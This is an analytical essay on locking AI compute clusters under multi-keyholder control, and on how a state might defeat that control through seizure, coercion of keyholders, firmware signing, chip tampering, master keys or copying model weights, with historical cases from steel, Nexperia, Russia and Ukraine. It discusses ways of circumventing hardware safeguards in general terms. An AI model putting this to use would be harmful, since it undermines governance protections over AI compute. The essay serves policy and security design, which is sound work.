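An institution cannot be tortured, and it outlives any one employee. It can also require more than one officer to sign. Suppose five institutions each require two of three officers, and each officer yields with probability 0.3. An institution then yields with probability 0.22, and a 3-of-5 rule among the institutions fails with probability 0.07, compared with 0.16 if the five keyholders are individuals. If officers are more likely to yield than to resist, this extra layer makes failure more likely. It also doesn't protect against a government that replaces the institution's managers or puts a trustee in charge.

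Rotating keyholders gives a state less time to find a keyholder's debts, affairs or vulnerable relatives. In practice, though, trusted people tend to stay. IANA's crypto officers and recovery shareholders are supposed to serve limited terms, but four of the 21 have held their positions since 2010. IANA also keeps a pool of 12 backups, which makes it easier to replace someone quickly.

A scheme could rotate signers much faster by drawing five at random each week from a large pool. If the state controlled a fifth of the pool, it would have at least three of the five signers in about 6 percent of weeks. Over a year, it would have a 96 percent chance of getting three or more signers at least once, and could use the cluster for about three weeks on average. This is much better than losing the cluster for good, provided that each set of signatures authorizes only a week of running time.

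## Nationalization and expropriation of AI facilities

A state can take over a data center without any keyholder's cooperation. It may take ownership of the facility, including its chips, or leave ownership unchanged and appoint its own managers. No government is known to have done either to a frontier AI cluster. The comparable cases involve steel mills, breweries, airliners and a maker of simple chips. In most of them, the new managers had legal control within a day or two, but they did not always get the supplies, designs and software that made the property useful.

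### The steel seizure of 1952

On April 8, 1952, hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman said a stoppage would endanger the troops fighting in the Korean War. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf, and the union called off the strike, so little changed inside the mills except who was legally in charge.

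The owners sued at once. A district judge ruled for them on April 29, but an appeals court suspended his order the next day. The government therefore held the mills for 55 days in all, until the Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three, on June 2 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, and that Truman had neither when he seized the steel mills. Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action defies Congress's express or implied will. If Congress has been silent, whether the president has the power depends on the circumstances. Jackson put the steel seizure at the weakest level because Congress had already chosen other ways to handle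 such emergencies.

Two statutes allowed seizures in 1952, but Truman had not met their conditions when he seized the steel mills. His lawyers called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." A president who wanted to seize an AI cluster would face the same choice between a slow statute and a fast order that a court may strike down.

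### Seizure powers that remain

Title II of the Defense Production Act, whose procedure Truman avoided, allowed the president to requisition equipment and facilities for defense. Congress let that title lapse in 1953. Title I, which the government might use to order keyholders to sign, has no comparable provision for taking possession of a facility.

The other statute remains in force as section 3816 of Title 50, and it does not require a war. If a company refuses or fails to deliver goods the president has ordered, the statute authorizes him to take "immediate possession" of its plant and run it through a government agency. But the order must be for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy, according to the text in Justia's *Utilization of industry* (2019). A data center's owner would argue that computing time is a service,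 not an article.

Large orders also take time. PolicyRisk's *Utilization of Industry* explains that for an order above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and then wait through 60 days of continuous congressional session. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, a cluster of 20,000 chips would cost $25 million in about three weeks.

Under multi-keyholder control, an owner might want to fill the order but be unable to because the other keyholders will not sign. That still counts as a failure to deliver under this section, so the government could seize the plant from a willing owner. The government would then have the same locked chips and still lack the other keyholders' signatures.

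GovInfo's *Industrial mobilization* describes a broader power that applies "in time of war or when war is imminent." The president may then order necessary products from any manufacturer and seize the plants of those that do not comply.

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president, once he proclaims a state or threat of war, close wire communication facilities or have the government use them, with compensation to the owners (GovInfo). A data center is not clearly such a facility, but the cables leading to it are. The power is therefore better suited to forcing a shutdown than to seizing a data center, because cutting the cables would keep new licenses from reaching the chips.

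The government can also use eminent domain, its general power to take property for public use. Under a 1931 law, title to land passes as soon as the government files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of the price. The government still needs a statute that authorizes the purchase and money to pay for it. The parties may also argue over whether removable servers go with the land. The president can use emergency economic powers to freeze foreign-owned property, but can confiscate it only during armed hostilities or after an attack.

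### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, which normally means market value. For a temporary seizure, the government pays rent and may also have to cover losses. It took over the Pewee Coal Company's mine in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made it pay $2,241.26 for losses caused by the government's management. Courts base compensation on what the owner lost, not what the government gained, so the government would probably owe rent on a locked cluster even if it never got the chips to run.

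This rule makes seizure expensive but hardly slows it down. If a statute authorizes the taking, courts generally let it proceed and leave the owner to sue for compensation. That compensation goes to the owner of the chips, so the other keyholders, who own no part of the cluster, would have little to claim.

### Control without ownership

Governments can get much of what they want from AI companies without buying or seizing them. In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis called this "soft nationalization", in which the state uses contracts, equity and oversight to control a company that remains in private hands.

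The United States has recently used all of these methods. The Pentagon sought control by contract when it demanded an "any lawful use" clause. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for subsidies it had already promised. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or production abroad. The export-control letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 was a severe form of oversight.

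A similar share in a company that holds a key could let the government veto the company's choice of directors or the transfer of its key to a more independent holder. The government would gain influence over how the company uses its key years before any dispute, without a seizure for a court to review.

The dispute with Anthropic also revived the argument over full nationalization. In March, Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned that AI companies that destroyed white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military would end up nationalized. Around the same time, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it might be better for a government to build artificial general intelligence, though he didn't think this was likely on the current path.

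Supporters of public ownership have two main arguments. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that startups cannot protect powerful AI systems from foreign spies, and that a technology this important to national security will end up in a government project anyway. The second argument is that public control is more legitimate, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Hegseth made a version of this argument when he objected to any vendor holding a veto over the military.

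Opponents argue that nationalization would remove a check on the president. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms and take him to court because it was a private company, whereas the director of a federal AI agency who did the same would probably have been fired immediately. Nationalization would also end competition between developers, and many researchers might leave. It could be very expensive, since a leading developer is worth at least hundreds of billions of dollars.

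Much depends on whether Congress could constrain a public project more tightly than the market and the courts constrain a private one. Congress could try to do so through multi-keyholder control, with the government owning the cluster and people outside the executive branch holding some of the keys. The president would then have to get past the locks to use the cluster.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

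Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes more than 110 billion transistors, diodes and other simple chips a year. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia made its wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, in Hamburg and Manchester. But about 70 percent of its shipments came from an assembly plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to the head of its Chinese unit (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

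The pressure to intervene came partly from Washington. According to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025), American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if it kept Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, as chief executive. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, a change that covered Nexperia.

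The next day the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he was concerned that Zhang was improperly moving the company's technology, money and assets abroad. The state took no shares. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) explains that the order barred the company for a year from relocating operations, firing executives or making certain other decisions without the government's permission.

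Control of Nexperia changed through a separate court case brought by some of its own officials. Amsterdam's Enterprise Chamber, a court for company disputes, suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. According to Just Auto, Wingtech complained that the judges issued their first rulings in a single day, October 1, before hearing its side. The Dutch judiciary maintains that this was not expropriation, since a Wingtech subsidiary still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost its voting majority (Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*).

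Within days, the Dutch side had control of the headquarters, the votes and the European factories, but not the plant in Dongguan. On October 4 China banned Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting certain products, and carmakers around the world began searching for chips. Later that month the headquarters cut off the plant's regular wafer supply. It said the Chinese unit was refusing to pay, had opened its own bank accounts and had taken the corporate seals, the stamps that make a company's documents binding in China. Even so, Nexperia estimated in November that the plant had enough stock to keep operating for several months.

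China lifted the export ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days. By then the governments could no longer reunite the company. The Enterprise Chamber's measures stayed in force, and the Chinese managers kept ignoring the headquarters.

The headquarters still controlled the group's software, and on March 3, 2026, it disabled the office accounts of every employee in China. Wang, Howe and Sterling of Reuters reported that this disrupted some production, though the Chinese unit said most operations were running again three days later. The headquarters denied that the lockout had prevented deliveries. The unit had prepared for a break, though it may not have expected this one. It had already moved more than 100 computers and other production equipment to its own networks, according to RX Electronics' *Nexperia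 BV Clarifies IT Governance Actions and Denies Impact on China Operations*.

Wafers took much longer to replace. The Chinese unit turned to domestic suppliers and made small batches of some parts from their wafers in March. By August, less than 11 months after the cutoff, its chief executive had announced mass production, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. This is the company's own account. In September it still expected to need until the end of the year to supply its three main product lines entirely from within China.

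The Dutch half has also recovered, by adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers. Its revenue rose 9.3 percent to $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). But it has written off its Chinese subsidiaries because it no longer controls them, which accounts for much of the $1.18 billion in one-off losses reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

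Each side now ignores the other's courts. A court in Dongguan has frozen about 2.1 billion yuan (roughly $315 million) of Nexperia's assets at Wingtech's request. On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech could be fined up to €300 million, but it says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The ruling also let the court-appointed officials look for outside investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes Wingtech's claim that the officials had proposed leaving Wingtech with the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny trying to divide the company, and the interim chief executive has said the two halves could still reunite.

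### Arm China

In 2018 the British chip designer Arm sold 51 percent of its Chinese subsidiary, Arm China, to a group of investors for $775 million. Two years later Arm China's board voted to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, over an alleged conflict of interest. Wu refused to leave. He had the company seal and was still its registered legal representative, so banks and officials had to deal with him. He kept control until April 2022, 22 months after the vote, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a replacement.

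Local officials took a long time to decide who controlled Arm China, though no state seized the company. Wu had the offices, the staff and the Chinese customers throughout, but not the engineers in Britain who produced Arm's main processor designs. Arm could have withheld new designs, but this would also have hurt Arm, because China brought in roughly a fifth of its revenue. A supplier that depends on the seized business for income may be slow to cut it off.

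### Russia's "temporary management"

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft, one of the European precedents cited in *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (ClickOrlando, 2026). President Putin responded in April 2023 with a decree that let the state manage the assets of owners from "unfriendly" countries. He used it that day on power companies owned by Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper, and in July on the Russian businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg.

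The foreign parents kept their shares on paper but lost all control of the companies. Russia got working dairies, breweries and power stations, along with their employees and cash. The takeovers were easier than the one at Nexperia because most of what the businesses needed was already in Russia. Carlsberg withdrew the licenses for its international brands, but its former subsidiary, Baltika, also had popular Russian brands. Police then arrested two Baltika executives, which gave staff good reason to cooperate with the new management.

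Foreign airliners are a closer comparison with a cluster because they also need parts and software from abroad. In March 2022, Russia let its airlines keep more than 400 leased jets that Western owners wanted back. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support, but the airlines stripped some planes to repair others and bought parts through intermediaries. Most of the fleet was still flying years later. However, airliners don't need a new signature from their maker every week to keep operating, as a cluster under multi-keyholder control might.

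### What owners got back

Investment treaties let foreign owners seek damages from a state before an international tribunal, but the process is slow. Wingtech notified the Dutch government of a claim on October 15, 2025, two weeks after the government intervened in Nexperia, and was seeking up to $8 billion (Sterling, 2026, *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure*). The notice started a six-month period for settlement talks. *Chip dispute escalates* (IO+, 2026) reports that Wingtech was still only planning to begin the arbitration in May 2026. No award has followed, and Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 fell 93 percent.

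Wingtech may also lose. A state can expropriate an investment indirectly, without taking title, but tribunals require a "substantial deprivation" of the owner's rights. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* questions whether the minister's order meets that test, since he never used it to block a decision. But the treaty also requires fair and equitable treatment and has no exception for national security. The Netherlands can also argue that a court took away Wingtech's votes, acting on a complaint from inside the company.

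Foreign owners of assets in Russia have generally recovered more by negotiating than by suing. Danone and Carlsberg both sold to Russian buyers in 2024 for far less than the businesses had been worth, with Carlsberg receiving about $320 million. Fortum began arbitration that year instead. Aircraft owners recovered billions from their insurers, but the largest group did not win its case in a London court until June 2025.

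Even owners who win outright against a state may collect nothing for decades. Shareholders in Yukos, a Russian oil company that the state broke up in the 2000s, began arbitration in 2005 and won $50 billion in 2014. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge to the award in October 2025, and Russia has still not paid.

These remedies might make a government hesitate to seize a locked cluster, especially if it depends on foreign investment, but they would not stop it from using the chips after a seizure. Because the remedies protect investors, a foreign university that only held a key would probably have no claim.

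### Taking over a locked cluster

The host state could seize the land, the building and the chips within a day. If it also took over the company that owned them, it would get that company's key, but in the Virginia example it would still need two more signatures.

Nexperia's headquarters controlled the patents, office accounts and wafers that its Chinese unit lacked. The patents mattered least, because only a court can enforce them and the local courts sided with the Chinese unit. The accounts mattered for about three days, but the wafers mattered for most of a year because no court order or change of network could produce them.

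License locks are meant to work like the missing wafers at Nexperia's Dongguan plant, since neither a friendly court nor a new network can replace a missing signature. An unexpired license is like the plant's leftover stock, which headquarters estimated would last several months. A cluster with seven-day licenses would stop within a week. The comparison fails if the state can break the lock, and whether it can is a technical question that cannot be settled from the Nexperia case.

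Updates would matter less at first because a cluster can keep running on the software it had on the day of the seizure, although faults and security holes would accumulate. The exception is an update that rewrites the approval rules. A state that had also seized the chipmaker might be able to issue such an update itself.

Spare parts would run out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even if each fault had ruined a different chip, the cluster would have lost only about 9 percent of its chips in a year at that rate. A state could accept that loss, or take parts from broken machines as Russia's airlines did.

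Staff behavior after a seizure is harder to predict. The steelworkers stayed in 1952 because their union preferred the government to the owners, and most of Nexperia's Chinese employees lived near the plant and had nowhere else to go. The engineers who run a large AI cluster can find work elsewhere, and foreign engineers, including some at the US-controlled data centers in the Gulf, can also go home. A state that plans ahead would hire its own operators before the seizure.

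## Running seized chips without the keys

A state that seizes a cluster can run it without new signatures until the existing licenses expire, and after that only if it breaks the lock. Designers choose how long the licenses last, but how long the lock would hold is much less certain, because nobody is known to have tested such a lock against a state.

### How much free use a seizer gets

Petrie assumes renewals from twice a day to once a month in his calculations for different versions of his off-switch. Aarne and Petrie use three months as an example interval for rule updates, but suggest perhaps one month for early versions that may need quick repairs.

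The table applies three lifetimes to a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that a state seizes just after a renewal. It compares how much the state could use the chips before expiry with the 54 days of Llama 3 training on Meta's 16,384 chips.

| License lifetime | Free chip-hours | Compared with Meta's 54 days | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 240,000 | 1% | 730 |
| 7 days | 3.4 million | 16% | 52 |
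| 3 months | 43 million | 203% | 4 |

A three-month license could therefore cover an entire large training run, while a one-week license would cover only part of it. But Ansari cites an estimate that adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it, so the work might fit into 12 hours. Using an existing model to search for software flaws takes no training. So short licenses are much better at preventing a state from training a new model than at preventing it from misusing one already on site.

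Petrie's licenses cover an amount of computation rather than a period of time, so a seizer could leave the chips idle and save the allowance for the job it cares about. If the owner had collected several licenses in advance, the seizer would have a larger reserve, unless designers capped the total a chip can store.

However, restarting a chip erases its allowance, so the soldiers can't use what remains if an employee cuts the power before they reach the control room. A state also loses any remaining allowance if it moves the chips to a safer site.

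### The cost of short licenses

A chip cannot detect whether it lost contact with the keyholders because of a seizure or a broken cable, so any licensed use held in reserve for accidents is also available to a state that seizes the chips. If the operator renews licenses when 24 hours of use remain, the cluster can run for a day without contact, but a seizer will always find at least a day of use left on the chips.

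If one renewal in a thousand fails for an innocent reason and there is no time to retry, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year is 52 percent with 12-hour licenses, 5 percent with weekly ones and 0.4 percent with quarterly ones. Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups, but a courier might not make the round trip in 12 hours.

Short licenses also make forced shutdown easier. To stop a cluster abroad, a government has to keep enough keyholders from signing to block renewal until the current licenses run out. It could do this by detaining them for a day if licenses last 12 hours, but with three-month licenses it would have to hold them for up to three months, which gives courts and other governments time to react.

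Frequent renewal would also require keyholders to automate signing. One of Petrie's calculations assumes 1,000 security circuits per chip, each needing its own license, or 20 million licenses per renewal for this cluster. The keyholders' machines would keep signing after a seizure until somebody switched them off. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three keyholders would have to notice the seizure and stop their machines before renewals ended, and the chips could still run until their last licenses expired. A quiet takeover under a secrecy order could therefore last much longer than one license lifetime.

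Designers must also decide what a chip does when its license expires. Ansari describes a proposal from the research institute RAND in which the chip falls back to 1 percent of its normal performance. A seizer of this cluster would then keep the equivalent of at most 200 unlocked chips indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie consider permanently allowing small computing jobs to protect ordinary users from abuse of the lock, which would also benefit a seizer.

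O'Gara and colleagues leave the best license size open. If the main worry is the host state, one to three days seems a sensible compromise. That is usually long enough to repair a link, but too short for much training.

### The chip maker as a hidden keyholder

AI chips depend on firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. According to Ansari, the H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and checks at startup that its firmware has a valid signature. If the license check is part of the firmware, whoever controls firmware signing can approve a version without the check, which makes the chip maker a hidden keyholder.

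The first locks to reach the market may well have this weakness. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware lock, which he considered the fastest kind to deploy because it uses security hardware that chips already have. The United States could try to compel an American chip maker to remove the lock, though Apple's dispute with the FBI exposed legal uncertainties about such orders. Most other states would have to steal the signing key or recruit an insider.

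Wiring the license check into the silicon would close this route, but Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. The keyholders could instead control firmware signing under the same threshold as licenses. But then the maker couldn't issue an emergency repair alone, and a known flaw would stay open while the keyholders deliberated.

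A state could also have a secret weakness built into the chips before they are sold. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than tampering with finished chips, because one change in design or manufacturing can affect an entire production run. But sabotage of this kind takes years of preparation, so it suits a government with influence over a chip industry better than a leader who wants to seize a cluster next month.

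Aarne and Petrie recommend detailed tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. But inspectors check whether a chip matches the approved design, so they would miss a weakness in the design itself. As a precedent, Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

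One suggested remedy is for rival blocs of states to supply overlapping parts of the lock, so that neither bloc's backdoor works without the other's. A country that wanted protection from its own government would therefore have to let foreigners build part of the lock.

### Tampering with one chip at a time

Computer security usually favors the attacker, who needs to find only one weakness. Petrie's scattered security circuits are meant to reverse this, since an attacker has to defeat most of them on every chip.

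Suppose a chip has 10,000 circuits and an attacker must alter 5,000 of them. If each alteration independently has a probability q of leaving the chip unharmed, the chip survives with probability q^5000. That is 0.7 percent for q = 0.999 and 61 percent for q = 0.9999. The redundancy therefore protects very well against a skilled attacker, but much less well against an almost perfect one. Even an almost perfect attacker would need to make 100 million alterations to free all 20,000 chips.

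Ansari concludes that a state with a specialized laboratory could alter individual chips, but that altering thousands would be economically implausible. He also doubts that Petrie's circuits can stay as small as planned once designers add all the necessary protections.

The flexHEG design relies on a single enclosure instead, which is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. Since the enclosure can disable the chip in response to a break-in, a failed attempt may destroy the chip the state wanted. Owners have reason to resist such a drastic response because, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, even rare false alarms add up in a large cluster. At one false alarm per 10,000 chips per month, this cluster would have two a month, and each might ruin a working chip.

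Researchers are cautious about whether any lock can resist a state. Petrie designs mainly against a covert private project with about $1 billion, and treats a state that openly attacks chips it holds as a more ambitious case. Aarne and Petrie do not expect early enclosures to fully resist tampering by someone with unrestricted access.

Ansari argues that locks only need to make a state's tampering leave evidence, much as nuclear inspections aim to detect cheating. Such evidence may be enough for a treaty, where a government fears getting caught, but it does little after a seizure, when the government has already acted openly and can keep inspectors out. O'Gara and colleagues call this an "openly adversarial" setting, in which attackers spend heavily and do not care about being discovered.

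However, a lock can be useful even if it is eventually broken. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips have a working life of about three years, so if breaking the locks on a new cluster took 18 months, half of that life would be gone.

### Shared flaws and master keys

Thousands of security circuits offer little protection if they all contain the same flaw. Someone who found a way to exploit it might be able to unlock every chip of that model for little more than the cost of unlocking one. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could find such a flaw in secret and quickly unlock a very large number of devices. If it did the research before the seizure, the lock might delay it by only hours.

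Petrie proposes mixing several circuit designs that rely on different security assumptions, including some that use no cryptography. If five unrelated designs each made up a fifth of the circuits, a flaw in one design would leave the other 80 percent of circuits working. Aarne and Petrie also suggest giving outside researchers randomly chosen devices to attack and rewarding those who succeed.

Mixed designs do not help if a state obtains a master signing key, because the state can then issue unlimited valid licenses. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, which reduces the damage from one theft. He also recommends keeping backups in several places in case somebody destroys a key, but each backup gives the state another place to raid.

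### Ukraine's inherited nuclear weapons

The closest historical test is Ukraine, which physically held nuclear weapons it could not launch. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads and 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles. Launch authority remained in Moscow with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the former Soviet states' joint forces, and the control cables also ran there.

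Ukraine gradually took over almost everything else. Bomber crews and many missile units swore loyalty to Ukraine during 1992, and the guards at the warhead stores had done so by mid-1993. Ukraine also had the factory that built 46 of the missiles and a firm that designed missile guidance systems. But in April 1992 that firm's director told Ukraine's leaders that without Russia's agreement they could not even add a "blocking button" to veto a launch.

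Published judgments differ widely on how quickly Ukraine could have gained independent control. Time reported that Russian officers expected Ukraine to need six months to a year to decipher the launch codes. Harvard's Belfer Center thought Ukraine had the scientific and technical capacity to develop what it lacked "in a relatively short time." Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of parliament and retired general, wrote in July 1993 that Ukraine had neither the money nor the time for an independent nuclear program and could keep a deterrent only in close cooperation with Russia.

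Tolubko's view carries particular weight because he was one of the few Ukrainians who openly wanted a nuclear deterrent, while the Russian officers had a reason to exaggerate the danger. Time also reported little doubt that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power, whereas Budjeryn finds that its leaders mostly wanted recognition, compensation and security guarantees. But the estimates are partly about different tasks. Deciphering the codes for existing weapons might take months, while maintaining and replacing an arsenal would require an entire industry.

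Maintenance was already a problem. According to the Russian journal Russia in Global Affairs, emergency work on warheads had to be done at the manufacturer's site, and upkeep fell into confusion after Ukraine took over the units. Russian military officials also said they would treat interference with the command systems as a direct military threat, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

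In January 1994, after holding the weapons for about two years without gaining the ability to launch them, Ukraine agreed to give them up in return for security assurances and fuel for its nuclear power plants. This is only weak evidence that the locks would have withstood a determined attack, because Ukraine said it had deliberately not sought control of the warheads. However, the Belfer Center mentions reports that Ukraine tried to gain control of the command systems.

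A single usable warhead would have mattered enormously to Ukraine, but a few unlocked chips are worth little, so a state with a locked AI cluster would need a way to unlock thousands of them. However, private keyholders could not threaten war if the state tried this.

The Ukrainian case therefore gives only one numerical estimate, and it comes from officers with a stake in the answer. If the state can compel the maker of a firmware lock to help, a few weeks is a reasonable guess for defeating it. For a mature lock built into the silicon, six months is a cautious planning figure. The actual time could be much longer if the state has to alter chips one by one, or much shorter if it already knows of a flaw.

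### What the state gains even if the locks hold

Even if the chips never run again, the state gets a building with cooling and a large power connection, which it could reuse for new chips. It also gets the ordinary servers and storage, which the locks on AI chips do not affect, and it may keep some of the staff. The state can also bargain with the chips, as Ukraine did with the Soviet nuclear weapons it inherited but could not use. It might offer to return the site in exchange for signatures.

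The weights of a finished model could be the most valuable thing a state gains from a seizure. License locks control computation, so they do not prevent anyone from copying unencrypted files off a disk. Aarne and Petrie point out that even when chips protect the weights, a state may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. It would then avoid the enormous cost of altering thousands of chips. The state could run the stolen model on unlocked hardware elsewhere, and would need far fewer chips than the developer used for training.

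Copying a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take only about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Even 12-hour licenses would give the state ample time if the model was running when soldiers arrived. Owners could encrypt stored weights and put the decryption key under the same threshold as the licenses. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures that erase model weights when they detect tampering, but a state that copies the weights through the cluster's normal software might never trigger the erasure.

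## Keys held abroad as a check on the home government

A state that cannot break the locks needs m signatures, and it can most easily coerce people on its own territory. Designers could therefore place enough keys in other countries that the home government (that of the host state) cannot collect m signatures alone. No AI cluster is known to have foreign keyholders, so the evidence comes mainly from nuclear weapons under shared control and from gold in a foreign vault.

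### How many keys to place abroad

A government that controls every domestic key still cannot run the chips if fewer than m keys are in the country, which is the case when the foreign keyholders form a blocking set. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a blocking set needs three keys, so the hypothetical Virginia cluster, with two keys abroad, is one short.

Some domestic keyholders may hold out and some foreign ones may give in. Suppose each domestic keyholder yields with probability 0.9 and each foreign one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With three keys at home and two abroad, there is a 0.729 probability that all three domestic keyholders yield and the government needs no foreign help. Cases in which it does need foreign help add about 0.046, bringing its chance of success to 0.78. If one domestic key moves abroad, the government always needs at least one foreign signature, and its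 chance falls to 0.22.

| Keys at home | Keys abroad | 3-of-5 fails if foreign keyholders yield with probability 0.1 | 3-of-5 fails if they yield with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The third foreign key makes the largest difference because the foreign keyholders then have enough keys to form a blocking set. Designers could instead keep three keys at home and raise the threshold to 4-of-5, which lowers the government's chance to 0.14. But the two foreign keyholders could then stop the cluster whenever they liked.

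The number of countries holding the foreign keys also matters. With two keys at home under a 3-of-5 rule, the government needs only one more, so it will look for the weakest of the three foreign keyholders. If they live in three countries, each with a 10 percent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent. If they all live in one country and sign only if its government gives in, the chance is 10 percent, but that country can shut down the cluster alone. Placing four keys in four foreign countries avoids both problems, because the home government would have to get two foreign keyholders to sign and no single foreign country could shut down the cluster. However, the host country would have only one of the five keys.

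### Forbidding the arrangement or recalling the keys

The home government might prevent the keys from going abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could, without asking Congress, stop an AI developer from relocating. Export controls cover AI chips even when a company is only moving its own chips abroad. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, once he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Violating either law can lead to prison. Redwood Research expects the government to use these powers even against a move to an allied country.

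The argument is about companies and only partly applies to keys. A developer would have to move millions of chips to leave the country, whereas smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time. A private key is a short number that a foreign keyholder can generate in their own country. Only the matching public key has to reach the chip maker, so nothing secret leaves the United States and export controls do little to prevent the arrangement.

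The emergency economic powers fit better. A contract that gives a foreigner a say over an American cluster is plausibly a transaction in which a foreigner has an interest. The president might forbid the cluster's owner from signing it, paying the foreign keyholders or sending them license requests.

Such a ban would end the scheme if it came before the locks were in use. If it came later, it would work against a government that wanted to run the cluster, because the cluster could no longer request or receive licenses, and the chips would stop when the last license expired. A government that foresaw this would act early, perhaps by requiring that every key to chips on its soil be held domestically. It could present the requirement as an ordinary security measure. The Biden administration required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, a rule that the government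 has since rescinded.

Whether a government can recall a key from abroad depends on who holds it. International law recognizes a state's claim to jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies abroad, as well as over its territory. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines totaling $60,000 against an American living in France who had ignored subpoenas to come home and testify, and the government could collect the money from his American property. The US government can therefore put pressure on an American auditing firm that keeps a key in its London office, or on an American professor who holds one in Zurich. The safest foreign keyholders are foreign nationals and institutions with little money, business or family in the host state. They should also keep their signing equipment off cloud services that the host state's companies run.

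### Pressure on the foreign government

A home government that cannot compel a foreign keyholder may pressure a government that can. Redwood Research gives three examples of the United States applying such pressure: it pushed international banks to disclose Americans' holdings, threatened allies to make them enforce chip restrictions against China, and used secondary sanctions to make European companies comply with its sanctions on Iran. Britain agreed to drop its first demand on Apple only after seven months, which suggests that such pressure can take months to work.

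The countries most likely to host keys for an American cluster depend heavily on American computing. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation. An American president could threaten to cut such countries off from chips or cloud services, and probably would if the locked cluster were important enough. This threat is a reason to take the 0.3 column of the table seriously.

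The United States also has a legal claim on many data centers outside its borders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 other countries, worth a total of $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects that reported AI uses, the American share was 56 percent by value. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 percent of the total value, though public data on Chinese projects is poor.

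Richardson and colleagues combine these figures with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 percent of the rest, the American government may have a legal claim on 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76 percent, of the total. This figure is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, the data end in the third quarter of 2024, and 36 percent of the investment has no known operator. A legal claim also may not give the American government control, since the host state has the building on its territory and its own claim on what happens inside.

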